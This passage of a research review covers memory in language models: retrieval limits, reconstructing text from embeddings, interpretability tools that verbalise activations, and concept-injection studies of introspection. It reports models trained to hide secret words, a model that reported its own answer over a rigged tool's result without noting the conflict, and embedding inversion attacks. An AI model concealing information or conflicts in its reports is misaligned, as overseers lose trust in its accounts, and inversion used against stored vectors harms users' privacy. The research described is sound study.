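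| GTE-ModernColBERT, multi-vector | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25, keyword search | 93.6% | 97.8% |

BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In effect, its vectors have a separate entry for every word in the vocabulary. A multi-vector model keeps one vector per token. For each query token, it finds the best match in the document, and it adds up the scores of these matches. "Quokkas" can therefore match one item on a long list, because the items don't have to share a single vector.

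Keyword search works less well when the query and the documents use different words for the same thing. When the researchers replaced the liked items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%. BM25 then did worse than most of the single-vector models.

The length of the vectors probably isn't the main reason for the failures on LIMIT. Weller and colleagues optimised vectors directly, without a language model, and found that 12 numbers per vector are enough to retrieve every pair among the 46 documents. Yet models with thousands of numbers per vector failed. Training an embedding model on similar questions about other items raised its share of right answers in the first ten results to 2.8% at most. Training it on the test questions themselves raised this to 98% or more, even with vectors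 of 32 numbers. Suitable vectors therefore exist, but the model didn't learn a general way to produce them.

*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two later studies that also conclude that geometry isn't the main difficulty in LIMIT. It adds that embedding models often do far worse than the arrangement of the documents would allow on realistic tests too. The choice of loss may be part of the problem. When Bangachev and colleagues optimised vectors directly, a loss that evaluates each query and document separately succeeded with much shorter vectors than InfoNCE did.

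Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it had the 46 documents in its prompt, so a transformer can retrieve these details when the documents' tokens are in its key-value cache. LIMIT is good evidence that embedding models from 2025 and earlier often lose information about individual items when they compress a long list into one vector, but it is poor evidence that longer vectors would solve the problem.

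### What happened together may not look alike

Similarity is also a poor guide to which things happened together. Suppose a user writes that they took the ferry, and in the next message that they lost an umbrella. If they later ask where the umbrella might be, a similarity search will find the second message but may miss the first, which doesn't mention an umbrella.

Jia and colleagues compare outside stores to the hippocampus partly because the hippocampus acts as an index that binds together the different parts of an experience. A similarity search has no such links. In *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026), Dury, an independent researcher, proposes learning them from which moments occur close together in time. He trained a small network to predict, from the vector of one moment, the vectors of moments within five steps of it. The program then searches for the stored vectors nearest to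 the prediction rather than to the cue.

Dury tested this in an artificial world of 20 rooms, using 500 journeys of 100 steps each. Only moments in the same room had similar vectors. The first item the network retrieved had occurred near the cue 97% of the time, compared with 0% for cosine similarity. When the associated moments were in another room, the network found 42.1% of them in its first 20 results and cosine similarity found none. The 42.1% fell to 4.4% when Dury shuffled the order of moments within each journey before training, so the network had learned from the timing.

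The network had learned these links by rote, however. Dury left a fifth of the moments out of the training cues, and when he later used those moments as cues, the network found none of their associates in other rooms. He considers this appropriate for memory of particular events, since nobody should remember an event they did not experience. But if the store saved the time of each moment, a much simpler program could do as well by looking up the cue and returning whatever came just before and after it. Dury compared his network with cosine similarity and a linear model, but not with a lookup by time. The network would be more useful if it could start from a new situation that resembles an old one, but the experiment with omitted cues suggests it cannot.

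### Searching once or several times

Some questions need more than one search. If a user asks whether they can visit their aunt in late October, the first search might find only the message about the aunt living in Orrin. A second search, based partly on that message, could find the message about the ferry. In *Evoking User Memory*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built RF-Mem, a system that decides when to continue searching. They named its two modes after familiarity and recollection in human memory.

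The system first retrieves the K most similar messages and calculates their average similarity,

s̄ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K.

The system returns these messages if their average score is above an upper threshold and searches further if it is below a lower one. If the average is between the two, the system converts the scores into shares with a softmax and computes their entropy. It stops if the entropy is low, which means that a few messages stand out, and otherwise continues searching.

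To continue, it groups the retrieved messages by similarity and averages the vectors in each group to get a centre g. It then forms a new query for each group,

x_new = αx + (1 − α)g + x₀

and scales it to length 1. Here x is the current query, x₀ is the original question and α is between 0 and 1. Adding x₀ every time keeps the search from drifting too far from the question.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on PersonaMem, a set of questions about simulated users with long chat histories. The accuracy of the language model's answers was:

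| What the model received | 32,000-token history | 128,000-token history | 1-million-token history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 38.5% | 31.2% | 27.3% |
| The whole history | 61.3% | 32.3% | Too long |
| Results of one search | 59.1% | 52.6% | 45.2% |
| Results of repeated search every time | 62.1% | 52.9% | 45.4% |
| Results of RF-Mem's choice between the two | 63.5% | 53.9% | 45.9% |

RF-Mem did best at every length, but its lead over a single search shrank from 4.4 percentage points to 0.7. With the shortest history, its retrieval took about 5 milliseconds per question, compared with 3 for a single search and 7 for repeated searches. Using some form of retrieval mattered far more for long histories. At 128,000 tokens, the model did barely better with the full history than with no history.

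The average similarity is a real familiarity signal because the system uses it without looking at the messages' contents. It resembles the summed match more than the nearest match. But the "familiarity" mode also returns saved text, so both modes produce recall. They differ in how many searches they make.

### What assistants save

In research systems, the store may contain whole messages, summaries, or networks of linked facts. Zhang and colleagues compared whole messages with summaries on the shortest histories. RF-Mem's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 53.1% when it used summaries from a system called MemoryBank instead of the original messages. The summaries saved computation by reducing the average input from about 3,600 tokens to 1,400, but they evidently left out details needed to answer later questions.

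Not all commercial assistants rely on vectors. In 2025, OpenAI distinguished ChatGPT's saved memories, which users could view and delete, from information the assistant drew from earlier chats. Anthropic's developer documentation that year described a memory tool that let Claude create, read and edit files in a folder the developer controlled. A model with such a tool can find a fact by opening the right file.

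### Rebuilding a text from its embedding

A trained network can sometimes turn an embedding, which a person can't read, back into the original text. The 2023 paper *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* introduced the best-known method, vec2text. One network makes a first guess at the text from its embedding. The program embeds the guess, and a second network uses the difference between the two embeddings to revise the wording. The program repeats both steps to bring the guess's embedding closer to the target. With the strongest settings in the study, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

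*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adapted the method to two commercial embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. If differences in capital letters and in spaces at the ends are ignored, the method recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and 18.5% and 31.6% from Mistral's model. Repeated phrases, such as questions about the symptoms of a disease, may have made the health texts easier to recover. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier 92%, because the texts were different and the attack used only five rounds of correction and a simple search for the wording. A stronger attack might recover more.

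It makes sense that so much of a short text survives, because an 80-character message takes up only 640 bits in a simple encoding, while a vector of 1,536 16-bit numbers takes up 24,576. The inexact reconstructions were usually close in meaning to the originals, according to an automatic measure of similarity, but Elaasar and Lopes did not separately check names and numbers, which can matter most for memory. For example, a reconstruction that changes the date of a ferry from the ninth of October to the nineteenth keeps almost all of the meaning but gives a passenger the wrong day.

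A system can therefore recall some of a text from its stored vector even after somebody deletes the words. This is also a privacy risk, since a company that keeps only embeddings may still hold recoverable messages. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) discusses adding noise to the vectors as a defence, though enough noise would also make searches less accurate.

Vec2text requires access to the model that produced the vectors, which gives the original text some protection, but translating between embedding spaces may weaken it. Two embedding models can produce vectors for the same text that look unrelated. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, which learns to convert one model's vectors into another's without examples of the same text embedded by both. In one test on groups of 8,192 texts, the translated vector was closest to the correct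 text's vector 99% of the time. The test texts came from the same dataset as the training texts, which makes the task easier. Still, somebody who obtained vectors from an unknown model might translate them into the space of a model they can access and reconstruct text from the result.

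## Can a model's internal states be translated into words?

Vec2text turns an embedding back into the text that produced it. Researchers who study an activation usually have the text already and want to know what the model has inferred from it. If a user tells an assistant that the Orrin ferry stops running on the ninth of October and then asks about crossing on the twentieth, the model's activations may encode the unstated conclusion that there will be no ferry before the reply begins. A probe can test for that conclusion only if a researcher thinks of it in advance and has labelled examples. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens all produce words from an activation without a new probe for each question.

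### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model they wanted to study. Its prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a film review is positive. In an early layer of the oracle, a program adds the activation v to the residual stream h at a placeholder:

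h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, whichever layer v came from. The oracle's later layers can then use v to answer the question.

The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the studied model had received, such as to talk like a pirate, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle received the activations for a short run of tokens and had to write up to 20 tokens that came just before or after it.

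One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2, each of which other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The word was in neither the prompt nor the training text, so a model could know it only by inferring it from the hints it was trained on. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, even though Karvonen and colleagues had never trained the oracle on activations from a model with a secret. For one of the three kinds of secret they tested, having the model continue a phrase like "The secret is" worked better than using its activations.

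An oracle is also a language model, so it can write a plausible answer even when the activation doesn't contain the information. A researcher who doesn't know the secret has no direct way to tell whether an answer came from the activation.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers, which are hard to get for the things researchers most want to know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used the activation itself to check the description. Their system has two parts, both made from the model under study. The verbaliser is a full copy of the model. It reads a fixed prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one token's vector, and writes a description z. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads only the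 description and produces a vector ĥ. Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

over many activations, all scaled to length 1. The researchers report success as the share of variance explained,

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gave an error of 0.5 and the system's error was 0.15, the share would be 0.7.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as if it were a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many pieces of text. They then trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start usually brought the share to between 0.3 and 0.4.

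The two parts then trained together. The reconstructor learned by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for descriptions that led to a good reconstruction. In outline, the reward is

−‖h − ĥ‖² − λ D(p, p₀)

where p is the verbaliser's probabilities for the next token, p₀ is what they were after the warm start, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p has moved from p₀. Without the second term, the two parts could drift into a code that works for them but means nothing to a reader. The finished systems recovered between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance.

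The descriptions apparently convey information through their ordinary meaning rather than a secret code, since translating them into French, paraphrasing them or shuffling their points made the reconstructions only slightly worse. But many of their claims about the text are false, and such errors were common throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise readers to look for repeated themes and not to trust single statements.

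### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens doesn't write sentences. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how strongly an activation tends to make the model write that token, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate the scores from the model's own derivatives, without training a second model. For each layer ℓ, they compute a matrix

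J_ℓ = average of ∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, L is the last layer, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The derivative tells us how much each number in the final stream changes when we slightly change each number in the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions in 1,000 texts. The scores for an activation are then

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

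where W is the model's usual final matrix. Without J_ℓ, this is the logit lens. The correction matters most in the earlier of the middle layers, where the logit lens often returns fragments of words.

The averaging matters too, because an activation's effect can vary between texts. An activation that carries "October" might mainly make the model write "autumn" in one text and "ninth" in another, but its most consistent effect across many texts is probably on "October" itself. The lens is therefore meant to pick out what the model could put into words, whether or not it is about to do so.

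Each token has its own direction in the residual stream at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the set of activations that can be built by adding a few of these directions, usually 25 at most. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of the variance. Its contents are readable only in a middle band of layers. The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the network and just the next token in the last few layers.

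The lens can only represent concepts as single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". It also returns an unordered set of words, so if it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell from the list how the model has connected them.

The lens's top words are also not a record of what the model has read. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were among the lens's top 25 at any comma, even when the researchers counted a word that appeared at any middle layer. Earlier words dropped out, although they were still in the key-value cache, where attention could retrieve them. When the list consisted of 80 animals, nearly all of them ranked in the top 25 at some middle layer once the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't reached yet. A word's appearance in the lens's top 25 is therefore poor evidence that the word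 was in the text. Similarly, a person who studies "thread" and "pin" may wrongly remember "needle".

### Changing the words to change the answer

A readable description could still have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answer. One way to check is to change the description, turn the change back into an activation and see what the model does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before it had written any of that line, the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited one of them, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

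Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

then added a scaled version of Δ to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time the intervention worked, and the line ended in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", Δ may have made that word more likely, whatever the model had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem because the edit didn't mention any particular answer. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference at a single token of the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind.

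With the Jacobian lens, researchers can exchange two concepts directly. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for "spider" and "ant". The program calculates the amounts c of the two directions in the activation h, exchanges them to get c′, and sets

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while it completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would end up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything at right angles to those two directions would stay the same. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

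Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this one, swapping the middle concept produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle concepts had its effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, so the animal seems to be represented before the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the direction for "spider" already includes some of the answer "8".

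The same substitution can also change the answers to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, though this was one of the more successful cases. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, substitutions succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked worst for numbers, which the model may represent in directions that the lens doesn't capture.

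Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They represented each middle concept by an average of activations, computed without the lens, and split that average into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

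### What survives when the word-like part is suppressed

If a model needed word-like representations for everything it recalls, removing them should severely impair its recall. At every token, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions from the residual stream over a range of middle layers. They kept any direction that corresponded to one of the model's ten most likely next words, so that it could still write its answer.

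Under the intervention, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and its predictions changed little at most positions in ordinary text. It did about as well as before at judging whether a review was positive, finding the odd word out, answering questions about a passage in the prompt, and answering multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. On questions with a hidden middle step, the strongest version of the intervention reduced its accuracy to close to zero. Its translations, summaries and analogies also became much worse. The intervention affected its performance on maths problems much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

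Gurnee and colleagues count simple factual recall among the abilities that survive, but their results are mixed. Answering a multiple-choice question is closer to recognition, because the right answer is among the options. When the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, attention can copy it. TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without options, is a better test of recall from the weights, and the model scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on it. Some of those questions combine several clues, which could explain part of the drop. The safest reading is that recognising a fact or copying it from the prompt needs little from the J-space, while producing a fact from the weights often needs more.

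Another experiment shows more directly that a model can use information without putting it into a word-like form. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while it read the question that followed. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both cases, but only the question about the author depended on that representation.

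In the other experiment, the model continued a text whose lines broke at about the same width, which requires keeping track of how many characters are in the line. The lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The same swap changed this answer to 65. The model evidently had the count in some form all along and converted it into something like a number word when the question required it.

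Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace", a proposal in neuroscience about why people can report, and reason with, only a small part of what their brains process. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The comparison is useful for understanding memory because it separates what a system has kept of an input from what it can say about it. A trace of an input can guide the model's next word even when the model can't report it.

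### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction is the wrong test of a description, because a description can give the reconstructor enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what that activation does in the model. Similarly, a visitor can use the description "the house with the red door" to find the right address without learning who lives there.

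Judged only by the loss, the best description might be an exact copy of the text the model had read. The reconstructor is made from the same layers that produced the activation, so with the full text it could come very close to recomputing that activation. Yet we would learn nothing from the copy about what the model had concluded from the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) mention copying as one of the degenerate solutions the loss allows, and they found signs of a milder version of the problem. They trained several of these systems on Qwen3-8B. After the first 100 training steps, the descriptions got worse at mentioning plausible methods the model might be using to solve a maths problem silently, while the reconstructions kept improving.

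Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used one released system's reconstructor as a judge to test the difference between identifying an activation and explaining it. The judge chose the correct description of an activation over descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. In a harder test, the alternatives were fluent descriptions of the same activation with one claim made false. The judge chose the original only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points and a sample of 35, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

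This is strong evidence that a good reconstruction doesn't show that each claim in a description is true, though it comes from a single system. The judge also had an advantage over a human reader, because it could compare each description with the real activation. But Denamganaï treated the original descriptions as true, and some may have contained errors, which would make the judge look worse than it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a weak effect in the same direction, with true claims contributing more to the reconstruction than false ones on average, but not reliably in single cases.

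Šekrst and Geld prefer the kind of test that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal feature for Texas and answered "Austin". Replacing this feature with one for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". If the model had not relied on the Texas feature, as the explanation claimed, the replacement might not have changed the answer. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" is the same kind of test.

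They accept that the edited descriptions changed the model's behaviour, but argue that this doesn't show what kind of state was changed. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, it could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer, and each would respond to the edit in the same way. This is a fair objection to calling the state a "belief". It matters less for a claim about memory, where it may be enough that the activation carries the content of the instruction and the model uses it.

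The criticism applies only partly to the Jacobian lens, because its scores are based on effects on the output rather than on a second model's success at reconstruction. But these effects are averaged over many texts, so a word that appears in the lens may have no effect in a particular text. For example, "Spanish" appeared in the lens while the model continued the Spanish passage, but replacing it made no difference.

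All three methods can also miss things. The autoencoder reads one layer at a time, and Bazzani and Mossing found that for six secret words, including "moon" and "ship", it did better with activations from an earlier layer than from the layer it was trained on. They also cite a later study by Karvonen and others, which tested how well several methods that read activations predict whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. These methods, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than using the conversation alone.

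Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had made part of this argument before these criticisms were published. They say that the loss doesn't require a description to have any relation to the activation's meaning, and they treat descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. Such checks supported several of the descriptions. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had a question translated into English but an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

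In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The model had not written down an answer before using the tool, but the descriptions suggested that it had already worked one out, stored it in its activations and later recalled it. A separate analysis of the model's features supported this, finding that the model attended to both numbers when it answered, but more strongly to the one it had computed earlier.

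Bazzani and Mossing add evidence that descriptions of a model's activations can contain information about a text that the model doesn't give when asked about the text directly. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of people who had written essays in English, and it was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. The same was true when it judged the period in which a book was written. The activations therefore contained the information in a form that another network could put into words. This doesn't show that Qwen3-8B used the information, and neither would finding it with a probe.

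They also tried to reduce the false claims. At the end of training, they added a reward for statements that another model judged to be true of the text and a penalty for false ones. This made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but applying it throughout training made them vague. The judge can only check claims about the text, so the reward doesn't directly check claims about what the model is doing with the text.

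## Can a model report what it remembers?

Most evidence about people's mental images comes from asking them, often with questionnaires about how vivid the images are. A language model can answer the same questions, but its training text contains many descriptions of how people remember. If a model recalls that the Orrin ferry stops on the ninth of October and a user asks how it remembered, it might write that it pictured the notice on the pier. That sentence is a likely continuation because people write such things, regardless of what happened in the model's activations.

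A report is evidence about an internal state only if that state helped to cause it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions, one of which is that the report must be accurate. Another is that it must depend on the state, so that a different state would lead to a different report. If a model calls itself a transformer only because it learned this in training, the report is accurate but fails this condition. A third is that the influence must run inside the network, not through text that the model has already written and can read back.

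Finally, the model must register something about the state before reporting it. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about" and then "love" because that has become the most probable next word, without having registered anything beforehand. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

### Planting a concept

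Lindsey's method, concept injection, puts a known state into the model and then asks about it. To get a vector for "bread", he records the activation just before the model replies to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activation for other words. In a new conversation, he adds the resulting vector v to the residual stream h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The prompt explains that a researcher will inject a "thought" on half of the trials, and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.

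A trial counts as a success only if the answer is coherent, names the injected concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the word. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, both from 2025, did best of the models tested. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one. Weak injections often had no effect, and strong ones produced garbled text. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm.

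The same vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", which suggests that injection does not just make the model more likely to answer "yes". The model also reported injections at a similar rate, 18% of 50 trials, when Lindsey told it that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. This is evidence against a second explanation, that the injection makes the model more likely to write about bread and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to do so.

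In a second experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. He then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models did both well above chance, so the injection hadn't just made them misread the sentence as containing the injected word. Lindsey does not find this very surprising, because some attention heads could retrieve the exact words from early layers and others could retrieve more abstract content from later ones, depending on the question.

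### Disowning a word

In the experiment closest to memory, a researcher asks the model to read a sentence and reply with the first word that comes to mind. The researcher then fills in the reply with a random word, such as "bread", so that the model appears to have said it. When the researcher asks whether it meant to say that, the model usually answers that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test but injected the vector for "bread" at the tokens of the sentence, before the reply. Opus 4.1 now disowned the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have the same effect. The most effective layer was slightly over halfway through the network. The layer that had worked best in the earlier experiments, about two-thirds of the way through, was not effective here, so a different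 mechanism is probably involved.

The text is the same with and without the injection, so the model can't be judging the reply from the words alone. Its answer also depends on the results of its computation while reading the sentence, which are stored in the key-value cache. Lindsey interprets this as checking the reply against an earlier intention. A weaker interpretation is that the injection made the sentence seem to be about bread, so "bread" looked like a reasonable reply when the model assessed it afterwards. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, but copying doesn't test how it understood the sentence.

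Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar dependence in Llama 3.1 70B without using an artificial vector. They paired prompts that specified a topic with prompts that left it open. When they inserted a reply on a particular topic after the open prompt, the model correctly judged that somebody else had written it. They could suppress this judgement by replacing the cached keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the matching specific prompt. The reverse replacement made the model deny writing a reply that it had written. This is good evidence that the model uses cached states, but those states also carry the user's request, so the model may be comparing the reply with what the user seems to have asked for rather than with a plan of its own.

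Models can also use simpler cues. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of supplied replies that went against its preferences, with no false alarms, mainly through mismatches in style.

### Detecting a concept after its removal

In Lindsey's first experiment, the injection continues while the model answers, so the model could be reporting its present state. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested for a trace of a past state. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, whose text was fixed in advance. They then removed the injection and asked the model about it, so only the cache could carry the injection's effects forward.

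With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how the cache preserves earlier states and summarising Lindsey's results, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The logit lens showed a strong "yes" signal around layers 58 to 62 of 64 that weakened in the last few layers. The model therefore usually denied the injection even though this signal was present internally.

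This signal also carried some information about which concept was injected. The researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice from layer 62. With the best of 24 prompts, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Overall, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a maximum of log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. The shuffled numbers rule out a simple tendency to write the injected word. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that the concept could have lingered in the cache and made the matching item stand out, without the model registering that anyone had injected it.

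The results also depended heavily on the prompt. The explanatory document lowered accuracy in Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen did about as well when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as a change to its weights. The injection also shifted Qwen's answers to some unrelated questions about common misconceptions by up to 25.8 percentage points, so part of the effect may be a general change in uncertain answers.

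### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's first experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. They measured detection and naming separately:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Correct naming, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
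| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The detection rates leave out incoherent replies and, unlike Lindsey's 20%, don't require correct naming, so they are not directly comparable with that figure. With so few control trials, the true false-alarm rates could still be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

"Apple" was the most common wrong guess in both models, though only Qwen gave it most of the time. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then fill in a likely word. They argue that when a model does name the right concept, it is because the injection has made it more likely to talk about that concept.

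Three further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers changed the model's earlier acknowledgement of the instructions from "Ok" to "Bread" when the injected concept was bread. This improved Qwen's naming of the concept by up to 17.7 points, but its detection of the injection by at most 11.4. In the second, they stopped the injection just before the answer. Detection hardly changed, but with injections in the later layers, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. In the third, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers, while correct ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

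In the second experiment, however, stopping the injection early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the right concept when the injection was in layers 20 to 40, where its detection was best. At those layers, what remained in the cache was apparently enough.

Some of the detections may also reflect a tendency to say "yes" to strange questions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Even at a setting where it reported injections into itself clearly more often, in 29% of coherent trials it claimed to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The absence of false alarms in the table doesn't rule out this tendency, because it applies only to trials without an injection.

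### Separate mechanisms in Gemma 3

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the components behind these reports in Gemma 3 27B. To measure naming separately from detection, they started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, then let the model name the concept. Detection worked best with injections in the middle layers, while naming improved with injections towards the late layers.

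The researchers examined the feed-forward layers with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation using a large set of features. Some of these features, called gate features, normally push the model towards answering "no". An injection activates many other features, each sensitive to particular directions, which together suppress the gate features and allow the model to answer "yes". This resembles the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which switches off when the model recognises a name.

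When the researchers returned the gate features to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, but naming fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This difference is stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than the pattern of wrong guesses. But the separation isn't complete, and the transcoders only approximate the original layers.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concept vectors simply point in a "yes" direction. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well, subtracted each vector from the other, and injected the two differences separately. If a single "yes" direction explained detection, the model could detect at most one of the two. It detected both for 23.3% of the pairs.

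The ability seems to come from later training. Before chat training, Gemma reported an injection about as often in trials without one (42.3%) as in trials with one. OLMo 3.1 32B's reports became informative only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, used a multiple-choice question instead of a yes-or-no one. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three smaller models named the right position in 44 to 66% of injection trials on average, though the researchers had selected concepts that worked well in earlier trials. Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. One group of attention heads influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two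 heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. So a model can report where its activations changed without having to identify the injected concept.

### Access to a state or detection of an anomaly

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models could tell an injection from an unusual prompt. In some trials, the researchers left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

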